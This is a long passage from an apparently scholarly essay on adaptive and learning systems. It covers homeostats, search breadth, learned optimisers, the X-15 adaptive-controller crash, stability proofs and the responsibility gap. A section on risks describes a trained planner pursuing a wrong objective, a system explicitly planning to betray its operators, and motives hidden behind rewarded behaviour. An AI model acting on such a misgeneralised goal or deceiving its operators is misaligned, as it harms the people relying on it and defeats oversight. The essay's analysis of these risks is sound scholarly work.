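Every physical machine has finitely many states, so none can produce new behaviour forever. In practice this limit is remote. A counter with 89 two-valued cells, about eleven bytes of memory, would take longer than the present age of the universe to repeat if it ticked a billion times a second. Yet the counter does nothing interesting, so the absence of repetition is a poor sign of openness. Setting a time horizon, as Hughes and colleagues do, answers the objection from finite states but weakens the claim. A system may be open-ended for a month or a century, but nobody can observe that it is open-ended forever.

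A second objection is that a huge lookup table can have a large range without learning anything. If the table is fixed and gives one answer for each input, its $R$ has only one member, however complicated the answers are. A table with a separate entry for every history is harder to dismiss, because it can copy a learning system exactly and then has the same reachable policies. For the adjusting thermostat with eleven possible corrections a day, such a table would need about $10^{109}$ entries to cover the histories of one month, while the thermostat needs only seven bits to store its set-point.

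A weekly heating timer with an on/off setting for each of 168 hours is a more convincing counterexample. It can hold $2^{168}$ schedules, and its owner can enter any of them. It has far more reachable policies than the thermostat, although most people would call the thermostat a learner and the timer merely programmable. The size of $R$ therefore can't define learning. It measures how much a device's behavior could change, regardless of who or what changes it.

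The most serious difficulty for open-endedness is that it depends on an observer. Hughes and colleagues reply that the claim becomes measurable once we specify the observer, just as a statement about learning becomes definite once we specify the basis. They also suggest that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached an ideal form of inference, but they leave this open. Such agreement is doubtful because, as with the drifting demand, two observers with the same knowledge can reach opposite verdicts by predicting different features of the same sequence.

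### A scale with one sharp line

The size of $R$ does sharply separate systems with a single reachable policy from systems with more. The fixed linear filter is on one side and the smoother on the other. But this division groups the programmable timer with the learners, and a system can change sides when the definition of an input changes.

Beyond that line, systems differ by degree, and only some can be definitively ranked. If two devices have the same inputs and outputs, one ranks higher when it can reach every policy the other can and more. For example, a thermostat with limits of 5 and 35 degrees ranks above one with limits of 10 and 30. A thermostat and a weekly timer can't be ranked this way, because each can reach policies that the other can't. VC dimension does rank them, giving the thermostat 1 and the timer 168, but it ignores what the policies are for.

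A search over programs is near the top of the scale, but its output interface can still limit it severely. Suppose such a search controls the heating through a relay that cuts the power whenever the reading is above 30 degrees. If readings run from 0 to 40 in tenths of a degree, up to $2^{301}$ on/off policies remain possible, but none heats the room when the reading is above 30. The builder can be sure of this without knowing which program the search will find, as long as the program cannot alter the relay or the sensor.

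## How widely the system searches

*Search breadth* is the number of different policies a system evaluates before it settles on one. The system can evaluate a policy directly, by following it and recording the result, or by inference, by calculating how well the policy would do. Search breadth is separate from the number of policies a system can reach, which doesn't tell us how the system comes to follow one of them. A weekly heating timer can hold more schedules than any computer could examine, but it never compares them, because its owner enters the one it follows.

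The bakery's smoother can reach many different forecasts, but it doesn't compare them. After a forecast of 90 and sales of 120, it sets the next forecast to 100 without checking whether 95 or 105 would be better. Suppose the bakery instead runs ten smoothers, each with a different weight, on its sales record every night and uses the one with the smallest past errors. That program evaluates ten policies by inference.

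### Ashby's homeostat

The homeostat, an electrical machine that W. Ross Ashby built in the 1940s, evaluates its policies directly. *Design for a Brain* (Ashby, 1952) describes four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The further a magnet swings from the centre, the more current its unit sends to coils that turn the other three magnets. For each incoming current, one control sets the direction and another sets how much of it reaches the coil. With some settings the magnets return to the centre after a push, but with others the disturbance grows as it passes between the units, and the magnets swing further out.

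The homeostat can change some of these settings itself. Each unit has a stepping switch with 25 positions, which connect components of different values. When a unit's magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and the switch steps from position to position at regular intervals until the magnet comes back. The four switches together have $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations of positions.

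This resetting is random only in that Ashby took the component values from a printed table of random numbers when he built the machine. It draws no new values while it runs. The homeostat's fixed rule acts on eight numbers, which are the positions of its four magnets and four switches.

Ashby tested a single unit by reversing a connection, which made its magnet run away. The first new switch position happened to work. When he reversed the connection again, the machine went through three unsuitable positions and kept the fourth. He also tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he designed the machine. The homeostat found a setting that was stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable when he removed it.

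### Bits of selection

One bit of selection halves a set of possibilities. Picking one particular setting of the homeostat therefore amounts to

$\log_2 390{,}625 = 4 \log_2 25 \approx 18.6$ bits.

This figure is a maximum. The homeostat stops at the first setting that keeps its magnets within limits, and many settings may do so. If a quarter of all settings work, stopping at one amounts to only two bits of selection. Some component values also repeat, so there may be fewer distinct policies than combinations.

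If a machine draws settings at random and a share $p$ of them works, it needs $1/p$ trials on average to find one that works, which amounts to selecting $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. Each further bit doubles the expected number of trials. A machine that had to find one particular setting and tried a new one every second could take four and a half days to go through them all, or 113 days with a fifth unit. Battle simulated the machine in a robot and reports in *Ashby's mobile homeostat* that adding units increased the time taken.

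Better feedback can give the same selection with far fewer trials. Suppose each of the four switches has exactly one right position. A machine that finds out only whether all four are right together may need 390,625 trials. If it can test each switch separately, 100 are enough. If each test also shows whether the position is too high or too low, the machine can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs at most five tests per switch, or 20 in all. All three procedures end with 18.6 bits of selection, because bits measure how narrow the result is, regardless of how many candidates the machine had to try.

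### Open-loop and closed-loop adaptation

Systems also differ in the information they use to choose a policy. In his entry for the *Encyclopaedia of Linguistics, Information and Control*, Gaines calls a controller open-loop adaptive if it identifies the current conditions and applies a policy prepared for them. A boiler that reads the outdoor temperature and looks up a water temperature in the installer's table works this way. A closed-loop adaptive controller measures how well its current and past policies have performed and uses the results to choose the next one. "Loop" here refers to how the controller selects policies, so a controller can use ordinary feedback and still be open-loop adaptive.

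Gaines compares a servo with a person doing the same tracking task by hand. Reversing the sign of the input makes the servo's corrections increase the error. A servo that used to halve the error at each step, from 4 to 2 to 1, would now increase it by half, from 4 to 6 to 9. The person reverses the direction of their response in less than half a second. Ashby gives the similar example of an aeroplane whose ailerons are connected backwards. An ordinary automatic pilot would increase the roll "to the very end", while a homeostat would increase it only until it was large enough to step the homeostat's switches.

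Gaines concludes that the servo is only open-loop adaptive and the person is closed-loop adaptive. Recovering from reversed steering doesn't by itself prove that the person is closed-loop adaptive. The controller that measures the effect $b$ of its push on a position $x$, and then pushes by $-x/b$, also recovers, and it is open-loop by his definition.

The difference appears when the designer's assumptions are wrong. Suppose the designer assumed that $b$ is either 1 or −1, so the controller infers only the sign and pushes by $-x$ or $+x$. If $b$ is really 3, the position goes from 4 to −8, then 16, then −32. The controller correctly infers each time that $b$ is positive, so it keeps pushing by $-x$. A closed-loop controller that dropped any policy under which the error grew could switch to $u = -x/2$, which halves the error at each step.

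Gaines thinks open-loop and closed-loop adaptation work best together. The open-loop part responds quickly to changes the designer expected, and the closed-loop part checks the results and corrects them if necessary.

He further divides closed-loop systems by how they pick the next candidate. Some change their policy at random until they find a satisfactory one, which he calls an evolutionary process. The homeostat belongs here, since its next setting doesn't depend on how badly the last one failed. Others, which he calls hill-climbing systems, follow definite rules based on past policies and their results. A bakery that raised its smoothing weight from 0.2 to 0.3, found that its errors shrank, and then tried 0.4 would be hill-climbing. This usually takes fewer trials than random change, but the bakery may stop at a weight that is better than nearby weights and worse than a distant one.

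### Optimisers, selection and control

AI safety researchers took up the question of what counts as searching because training might produce a system that does its own searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective that the system itself explicitly represents. The definition concerns the algorithm a system runs, not how good its results are. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it is not an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

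Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) responds that this covers only one kind of optimisation. In *selection*, a process can try any candidate and get feedback on it, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a process takes a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't go back and try another route, and each turn affects which turns remain possible. We can measure selection by comparing the result with a randomly chosen candidate. To measure control, we have to decide which other paths the missile might have taken, and people may decide differently.

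UCB1 compares the indices of all its slot machines before each play. Under a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this makes UCB1 an optimiser, although with ten machines it compares only ten options. Demski classes bandit problems as control because the player keeps the result of every trial.

A chess engine is an optimiser by the first definition and a combination of both kinds by the second. It plays one game in which every move counts, and it chooses each move by searching possible continuations. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so choosing one amounts to about five bits, however many continuations the engine examines.

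Gradient descent is hard to classify. In its plain form, it takes each step without comparing candidates or checking whether the loss fell. In the one-weight network, it is the same calculation as the bakery's smoothing, so it would be odd to say that only one of them searches. Yet Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, and Demski puts gradient descent on the selection side.

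The two processes differ in when their results are used. The bakery bakes by every forecast, so it relies on the smoother's result after each calculation. A developer can run a million steps on stored examples and use only the final weights, so the run evaluates up to a million settings before anyone relies on one. The same arithmetic can therefore search more or less widely depending on how it is used. This fits Demski's suggestion that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system. He also considers defining selection as a process in which only the end result matters and control as one in which every step does, but he thinks natural selection is a counterexample, because it is a form of selection even though each generation has to survive.

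### Copying the result of a search

Suppose an engineer waits until a homeostat is stable, notes the four switch positions, and builds a second machine with those component values soldered in. Both machines bring their magnets back to the centre after a small push. The copy has no switches, so it can't search for a new setting, but nobody can distinguish the machines by their behaviour as long as the magnets stay within their limits. If someone reverses the same connection in both machines, the original finds a new stable setting, while the copy's magnets keep moving away from the centre.

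In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) made a copy of this kind from Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches. They used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning for 15.3 billion combinations of position and move, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor. They trained a neural network with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. Without searching through continuations, the network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast online games against humans. Few of the positions in its games appear in the training data, so it can't simply be recalling answers.

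The copy was rated 2299 against other programs, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish it learned from. Some of its mistakes came from the training data, which gave every forced win the same value, 100 per cent, so the network did not learn to prefer a checkmate in three moves to one in five. It could switch between winning plans until it no longer had a win. Ruoss and colleagues corrected this by consulting Stockfish when the five best moves all appeared to be winning, which brought some search back into the running system.

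Even without that correction, the program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. Under a literal reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, it is still an optimiser that looks one move ahead. Ruoss and colleagues also trained smaller networks to predict Stockfish's move directly, without scoring each move. These networks solved 66 per cent of a set of chess puzzles, while networks that scored each move solved 83 per cent but had far more training examples.

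A copy may also search internally, even if its programmers gave it no search procedure. The move-choosing network of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, learns to predict how often a tree search will visit each move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that this network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban by trial and reward. The network formed internal plans by a process resembling a search from both ends at once, and changing those plans changed its moves. It also came to benefit from extra computing time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) traces much of the mechanism that builds such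 plans.

An internal search doesn't always determine the output. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined which move Leela's network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the right solution appeared partway through the network but the final output was a different, usually quieter move. The network's look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. When they weakened its learned preference for safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

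A copy of a searching system may itself search even if its code contains no search procedure. But a lookup table with an entry for every history could copy the system's behaviour exactly without searching. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that we can recover the causal structure of an environment from a policy that stays close to optimal when the environment changes. A table that reproduced such a policy would therefore contain a great deal of information about the world, but looking up an entry would still not be a search. How widely a system searches in use depends on its mechanism, which behaviour alone can't always reveal.

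### Dividing the search between design and use

The soldered homeostat does no searching while it runs, but its settings came from the original's trials, so its search breadth depends on whether we count those trials. We need both figures, because designers can move work between a system's design and its operation. Ashby saw this as an advantage of his machine. He estimated that the designer of an ordinary linear system with a thousand variables has to adjust at least a thousand parameters to make it stable, while the designer of a machine like the homeostat has to specify only about six things and the machine finds the rest by trial.

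Hubinger and colleagues give a simple model of when each arrangement pays. Training has $P$ bits of selection to spend on $N$ kinds of situation, each of which requires a different policy. It costs $f(x)$ bits to produce a system that can do $x$ bits of selection itself whenever it is used. The total for each situation is then

$\dfrac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$

Suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of search in use takes 50 bits of training, so $x$ can be at most 20. With ten situations, putting all the training into prepared policies gives 100 bits for each situation, while putting it all into search gives only 20. With a hundred situations, prepared policies get only 10 bits each, while search still gives 20. Its creators call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it explains why search in use becomes more useful as the number of situations grows. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*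 (2021) measured this trade-off for programs that play the board game Hex, and found that computing during training and computing during play could substitute for each other in a simple way. It gives a similar explanation, that a search during play has to deal only with the current position, while training has to prepare for all positions.

Moving a search into training can also narrow what a system tries later, as it has in some language models. Developers often measure the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a program can check the answers, making $k$ attempts and keeping a correct one is a search of breadth up to $k$. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that further training raised first-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell. The further-trained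 model found familiar solutions sooner but missed some that the original would eventually have found.

Reinforcement learning can also add new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model failed to solve any of a family of puzzles in 128 attempts, but solved all of them after training in stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation for the conflicting results, which is that reinforcement learning adds new abilities when the model's earlier training covered the task only thinly and the new problems are at the edge of what it can already do.

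### Risks of each kind of search

A system that searches in use can respond to a new situation with an action nobody has seen before, which is dangerous if it searches for the wrong thing. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door was red. It may have learned to look for red objects rather than doors. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, a good planner with this objective would head efficiently for the red objects. A version with only prepared moves would be more likely to blunder about, which may be less harmful, though a blunder can also be serious in a car or a power station. Demski warns that a controller without internal search can also pursue something harmful very effectively. He thinks it could not explicitly plan to betray its operators, but admits that researchers understand such systems poorly.

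The history of a search gives different information about risk. Ruoss and colleagues argue that a network trained to copy an engine is unlikely to become much better than that engine, so it has little potential to develop unknown abilities. Self-play has no teacher to set such a limit. But even a complete record of training may not reveal what a system is trying to do. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in an essay that many motivations would lead an AI to behave in ways that training rewards.

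History matters even more if the process that produced a system can run again. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room, so by this definition the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, the paper counts a network with frozen weights as an agent only together with its training. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) leaves out the creation process and looks for agency only in the machine. That suits an inspector judging a single device, but it would miss the search that continues when a company keeps retraining its product, as the makers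 of Cursor Tab do.

Where a system tests its candidates also affects the risk. A chess engine rejects a bad move in its calculations, without moving a piece on the board. The homeostat has to let a magnet swing 45 degrees before it gives up a setting. Ashby wrote that an automatic pilot built on his principle "could safely be joined to the ailerons at random". That would be true only if the aeroplane had enough height to survive the settings that failed.

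## What the designer can foresee

Anyone who joined Ashby's automatic pilot to the ailerons at random would know its rule completely, but not how far the aeroplane would fall before the pilot found a working setting. The rule is only one of four things a designer might know in advance:

- the *rule*, which gives the next state and the output for every state and input
- the *path*, the sequence of states and outputs that follows from particular inputs
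- the *inputs* the system will actually receive
- a *bound*, a statement that stays true on every path

The rule, the starting state and the inputs together determine the path of a deterministic system, but someone still has to work that path out. A designer who can't predict the path can sometimes prove a bound on it.

### Foresight for a smoother and a bandit

The bakery's smoother moves its forecast a third of the way towards each day's sales, so the baker can work out its forecasts for any sales figures she has. She can't do this for next month because she doesn't know next month's sales. Even so, if the shop never sells more than 200 loaves a day, she knows that the forecast will never move by more than 67 loaves in a day. She also knows that it will stay between 0 and 200, because an average of two numbers in that range is also in it.

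These bounds depend on the assumption about sales. If an assistant types 1,200 instead of 120, the forecast jumps from 90 to 460. The programmer can prevent this by making the program reject any entry above 200.

Predicting the path of the bandit algorithm UCB1 is harder, because its choices determine which payoffs it receives. With two slot machines and 100 plays, there are $2^{100}$ possible sequences of wins and losses, or about $10^{30}$. Auer and colleagues nevertheless proved a limit on its expected loss compared with always playing the better machine. If the average payoffs of two machines differ by $\Delta$, the expected loss after $n$ plays is at most

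$\dfrac{8 \ln n}{\Delta} + \left(1 + \dfrac{\pi^2}{3}\right)\Delta$

For machines that pay out 80 and 30 per cent of the time, $\Delta$ is 0.5.

| Plays | Limit on UCB1's expected loss | Expected loss from always playing the worse machine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 113 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 223 | 500,000 |

The limit is useless for 100 plays, since even the worst possible player would lose only 50 on average, but it is very informative for a million. It applies to the average loss over all possible runs, so the loss in an unlucky run can be higher. It also assumes that the machines' payoff rates never change.

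A weaker statement about UCB1 holds for every possible sequence of payoffs. With two machines, UCB1 plays each at least 12 times in the first 1,000 plays, because a machine's index keeps rising while it isn't played. A website that uses UCB1 to choose between two headlines will therefore show each one at least 12 times in the first 1,000 views, however badly it performs.

### Whether a machine can exceed its maker

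In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, the Analytical Engine, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. The idea lasted well into the computer age. Good (1962) mentions a cliché of computing conferences, that a computer never departs from its program "except when it goes wrong".

Turing replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he rushed the calculation of what they would do or skipped it. He thought people deny that machines can surprise us because they wrongly assume that anyone who knows a fact sees all its consequences at once. By the same reasoning, a designer may know a system's rule without knowing which states it will pass through. But surprise is weak evidence of originality, since a careless person may be surprised by the total on an adding machine.

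Turing observed that someone who programs an ordinary computation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment, and struggles to do so. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it, but may still predict its behaviour to some extent. Lovelace's objection is weakest in the phrase "know how to order", because we can know how to order a machine to learn from its games without knowing what it will learn.

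In *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?* (1952), Ashby argued that a machine can gain skill that its designer didn't supply. It can generate variations at random, try them in play and keep those that win, much as natural selection does. The designer supplies only the test. Suppose a chess program involves ten yes-or-no design choices, and its designer has no idea which are best. A tournament among the 1,024 possible versions can still pick a winner from the results of the games.

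The weakness of this argument is the amount of computation the search requires, since forty such choices produce about a trillion versions. The designer also decides what counts as winning, so a program can play chess better than its designer without being better at anything else.

A program can also beat its designer while remaining under the designer's control. Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) accepted that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer", but added that the designer could easily weaken its play.

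In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, described checkers programs that assigned numerical weights to features such as the value and mobility of the pieces. From time to time, a program stopped playing and worked out which weights best matched the games it had won. After some hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such machines escape from their maker's "completely effective control".

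Wiener's main argument is that even if people can eventually understand any machine they build, they may understand it too late to prevent harm. He imagines a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. A huge stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts the owner before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener writes that if we can't intervene in time, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really want.

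The bottle factory can ruin its owner without learning anything, so this danger comes from speed and a badly chosen goal. The checkers example does not show that a learner's behaviour is entirely unforeseeable. Wiener pointed out that these programs played clumsily near the end of a game because they used the same strategy at every stage, although positions with few pieces call for a different one.

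Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's learning checkers program, replied in *Science* later that year. In the reply, excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine is not a genie and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He held that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's, or derive from the programmer's intentions by rules the programmer specified.

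This reply is weakest where it relies on what follows from the programmer's intentions. The unsaleable bottles also follow from the factory owner's instructions, but he neither foresaw nor wanted them. A machine can mechanically follow rules whose consequences nobody has worked out. Someone can therefore disagree with Samuel without believing in magic or thinking that the human will is an illusion, which he thought were the only options.

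Wiener and Samuel disagree less than their tone suggests. The programmer supplied the rule, as Samuel says, but may not know the path the system will take in time to act on it, as Wiener says.

### Adaptive controllers that surprised their makers

Early designers of adaptive flight controllers often knew the rule a controller followed but not how it would behave. In his lecture slides *Adaptive Control – A Perspective* (2018), Åström calls the 1950s and 1960s "the brave era", when engineers would develop an idea, "hack a system and fly it".

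One popular method was the MIT rule, which dates from 1958. It adjusts a controller's parameters in the direction that reduces the error between the machine's output and a desired output. A simple version shows how this can go wrong. A controller multiplies each command $c$ by a gain $\theta$, whose correct value is 1, so the error is $(\theta - 1)c$. After each command it applies

$\theta' = \theta - 0.1\,(\theta - 1)\,c^2$

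which multiplies the gain's distance from 1 by $1 - 0.1c^2$. With commands of size 1, that distance shrinks by a tenth at each step. With commands of size 5, it grows by half and changes sign each time, so a gain of 1.2 becomes 0.7, then 1.45, then 0.325. An engineer who tested the controller only with small commands would see it improve steadily. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that the MIT rule can cause instability especially when there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the parameters.

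Sometimes the results were a pleasant surprise. In 1973, engineers in Lund used a home-made modem and a telephone line to connect a self-tuning regulator to an ore crusher 1,400 kilometres away in Kiruna. A self-tuning regulator estimates how a process responds and adjusts its control accordingly. The basic method took about 35 lines of code. Åström's summary of the approach is to "Forget Physics!" and hope that it works. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kilowatts.

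### The X-15 crash

On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

The controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own gains, which determined how strongly the control surfaces responded. The same movement of a surface has a much larger effect in dense air than in thin air, so the gain has to come down as the aircraft descends.

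Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight second by second in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after launch, the motor of an experiment on the wing tip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported two malfunction lights and later the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. The flight controller repeatedly told him he was doing well. The aircraft drifted off its heading and went into a spin.

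The X-15 came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. NASA's *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV* attributes the recovery to some combination of Adams's technique and the aircraft's natural stability. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. After another 17 seconds, the aircraft began to break up.

The original accident board concluded that Adams lost control because he was distracted, misread his instruments and possibly had vertigo. It also found that the electrical disturbance had made the control system less effective and added to his workload.

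Barshi and his co-authors emphasise the equipment and the organisation more. They find no evidence that disorientation affected Adams's flying during the climb or the experiments. In their account, the arcing started the accident, and managers had not required anyone to test the experiment under flight conditions. Ground control could probably have saved the flight by aborting it when the malfunctions became clear. Adams also had to use one instrument in two different modes, with no backup source of reliable data, and he apparently forgot to switch off the MH-96 when he took over manual control.

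They nevertheless attribute the final destruction to the MH-96, whose oscillations overloaded the structure. Engineers already knew that the controller tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* mentions only the controller, citing a NASA report that blamed the crash on "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". That explains the break-up but not how the aircraft got into the dive.

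The engineers therefore knew the rule and one dangerous thing it could do. This was the aircraft's 65th flight, so they also had plenty of experience with it. They had not foreseen the electrical fault and had no guarantee that the controller would stay within safe limits after such a fault.

In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the circumstances of the accident in a simulation with a detailed model of the MH-96, then designed a replacement that they call provably correct. The protection such a proof gives depends on its assumptions.

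### What a stability proof covers

Consider a machine whose output $y$ changes at the rate $ay + u$, where $u$ is the control action. The designer does not know $a$. If it is positive, the output grows unless the controller intervenes. The following rule keeps increasing its gain $\theta$ until the output is zero:

$u = -\theta y, \qquad \dfrac{d\theta}{dt} = y^2$

The proof that this works follows one quantity, $y^2 + (\theta - a)^2$. Its rate of change is

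$2y^2(a - \theta) + 2(\theta - a)y^2 = 0$

so it stays constant and the pair $(\theta, y)$ moves along a circle. Suppose $y$ starts at 2, $\theta$ starts at 0 and $a$ is 3. The radius is $\sqrt{13}$, or about 3.6, so the output rises to 3.6, then falls towards zero while the gain approaches 6.6. A designer who knows only that $a$ is at most 3 can't predict the path, but can be certain that the output will never exceed 3.6.

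A Lyapunov function is a quantity that never increases along any path a system can take. Åström uses one to prove that a controller with two adjustable gains can make a machine copy the behaviour of a chosen model. The error between the machine and the model always goes to zero, but this does not prove that the gains reach their correct values.

He also gives a 1980 theorem for self-tuning regulators, which guarantees that all signals stay within bounds and that the controller approaches the best possible one. The designer must know the machine's time delay and the sign of its response, as such proofs usually require, and also an upper limit on how complicated its dynamics are. It must also be possible to cancel the machine's response without ever-growing control signals.

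Charles Rohrs and his colleagues tested proofs of this kind in simulations published in full in 1985. Their simulated machine took about a second to respond. They added a small part that responded roughly fifteen times as fast, which the controller's design ignored. Engineers call such omitted behaviour unmodelled dynamics. The machine is stable under any amount of feedback without the fast part, but once it is added, a feedback gain above 17 makes the output oscillate more and more widely.

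The controller had one gain on the command, $\theta_1$, and another on the output, $\theta_2$. Under a constant command, the output settles at

$\dfrac{2\theta_1}{1 + 2\theta_2}$

times the command, which is exactly right whenever $\theta_1$ is one half more than $\theta_2$. The intended gains of 1.5 and 1 satisfy this condition, but so do 17.5 and 17, which are at the edge of instability. In one simulation, a small regular disturbance slowly pushed the gains upwards until the system became unstable, although the command never changed.

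The proofs were still correct, because the fast part violated their assumption about the machine's complexity. But every real machine has some fast behaviour that its model leaves out. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe two kinds of remedy that researchers developed. One keeps the command signals varied enough to identify the right parameters. The other changes the adaptation rule, for example by stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected disturbance. They compare such changes with regularisation in machine learning, which discourages needlessly large weights.

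### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines cause some harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and can control it, but neither the manufacturer nor the operator of a learning machine can predict how it will behave after learning in use. Matthias concluded that society must either accept this gap or stop using such machines.

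Matteo Santoro and colleagues (2008) argued that society can assign liability for damage a learning robot causes even if nobody could have predicted it, much as the law often holds owners liable for damage their animals cause. This can determine who must compensate the victim, but not necessarily who is to blame.

Deborah Johnson (2015) argued that whether a responsibility gap arises depends on human choices, because people decide whether to build and release machines that nobody can control, and can be held responsible for that decision. Daniel Tigard (2021) denied that there is a gap, because our practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to deal with such machines. John Danaher (2022) accepted that gaps exist but thought that some are welcome, since they can spare people the burden of tragic choices.

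Samuel would probably have sided with Johnson. In a review of an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) still objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". The X-15 crash somewhat supports him, because people had left the experiment untested, continued the flight and tolerated a known fault in the controller.

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from learning to unpredictability. The bakery's smoother learns, but its programmer can say exactly how far a day's sales can move the forecast. If the forecast jumps to 460 because the program accepts absurd entries, the programmer is responsible. They could have foreseen the jump and prevented it with a bound on sales entries, without predicting the forecast's path. Regulators can use bounds similarly when they approve a range of changes in advance.

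A learning machine may still cause harm in circumstances that nobody could reasonably have expected, even if its manufacturer has proved a sensible bound and carefully tested the bound's assumptions. Perhaps nobody deserves blame in that case, but the same would be true if the machine could not learn.

### Programs that do not learn

In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Grabiner (1986), in *Computers and the Nature of Man*, explains that it worked simply, by responding to certain words with prepared phrases. If the user mentioned a mother, for example, it asked about the user's family. When nothing matched, it returned to an earlier topic that the user had introduced with the word "my". It stored these topics, but its script never changed.

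Weizenbaum could predict ELIZA's replies, but he had not foreseen how people would respond to them. He was shocked when people treated the program as if it could think and care, and when some proposed using such programs to provide cheap therapy on a large scale.

Some other programs give replies that even their makers may not understand. Grabiner notes Weizenbaum's argument that a programmer can use trial and error to get a program to perform a task without fully understanding how it does so. Such a program can be too complex to predict, even if it stores nothing between uses.

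A very short program can be hard to predict too. One such program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by three and adds one. It repeats this until the result is 1. Starting from 26 takes ten steps, while starting from 27 takes 111 and produces numbers as high as 9,232. Mathematicians spent more than eighty years trying to prove that the program stops for every starting number.

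No general method can settle such questions for all programs. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a given program, with a given input, would eventually stop. We could then write a program $D$ that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. $D$ runs forever if the result is yes and stops if the result is no. When $D$ is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker is wrong about $D$, so no checker that is always right can exist.

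Turing describes a related result about machines that try to determine, from a description of another machine, whether it will ever answer "yes" to any question. Any such machine will give a wrong answer, or none, for some descriptions. In 1953 Henry Rice extended such results to every question about what a program computes, except questions with the same answer for all programs.

These proofs apply to programs with unlimited memory. A program with finite memory must eventually stop or repeat a state, so in principle someone can run it and see which. But with the Manchester computer's $2^{165{,}000}$ states, that could take far longer than the age of the universe.

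Undecidability is a greater problem for an inspector who must judge any program submitted than for a designer who can choose which program to write. A designer who uses only loops that run a fixed number of times can be certain that the program will stop. A designer also does not have to determine whether a heating program will ever call for heat above 30 degrees if a relay cuts the power at that temperature.

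### Learning, complexity and unknown inputs

Whether a system learns is therefore a poor guide to how well its designer can foresee its behaviour. The smoother has simple bounds even though it learns, while the halving-and-tripling program, which doesn't learn, has been hard to analyse for decades. Complexity is a better guide to whether anyone can work out the path a system will take, but it is imperfect, because that program is hard to predict despite being short.

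Unknown inputs best explain the practical failures. The simple version of the MIT rule fails on large commands, the X-15 had an electrical fault, and Rohrs's controllers were subject to a disturbance while running a machine that differed from the model. ELIZA, which did not learn, had users who trusted it. In each case the designer knew the rule but had not expected these conditions or had left them out of the analysis.

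Learning gives unknown inputs lasting effects. The adjusting thermostat's response tonight depends on every correction since it was installed, including those a child made while playing with the dial last winter.

The thermostat's owner can still predict that response by reading the set-point on the display, without knowing anything about the child. A neural network's owner can also read all its weights, but with billions of them, the owner may learn little about what the network will do next.

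## What happens when adaptive rules interact

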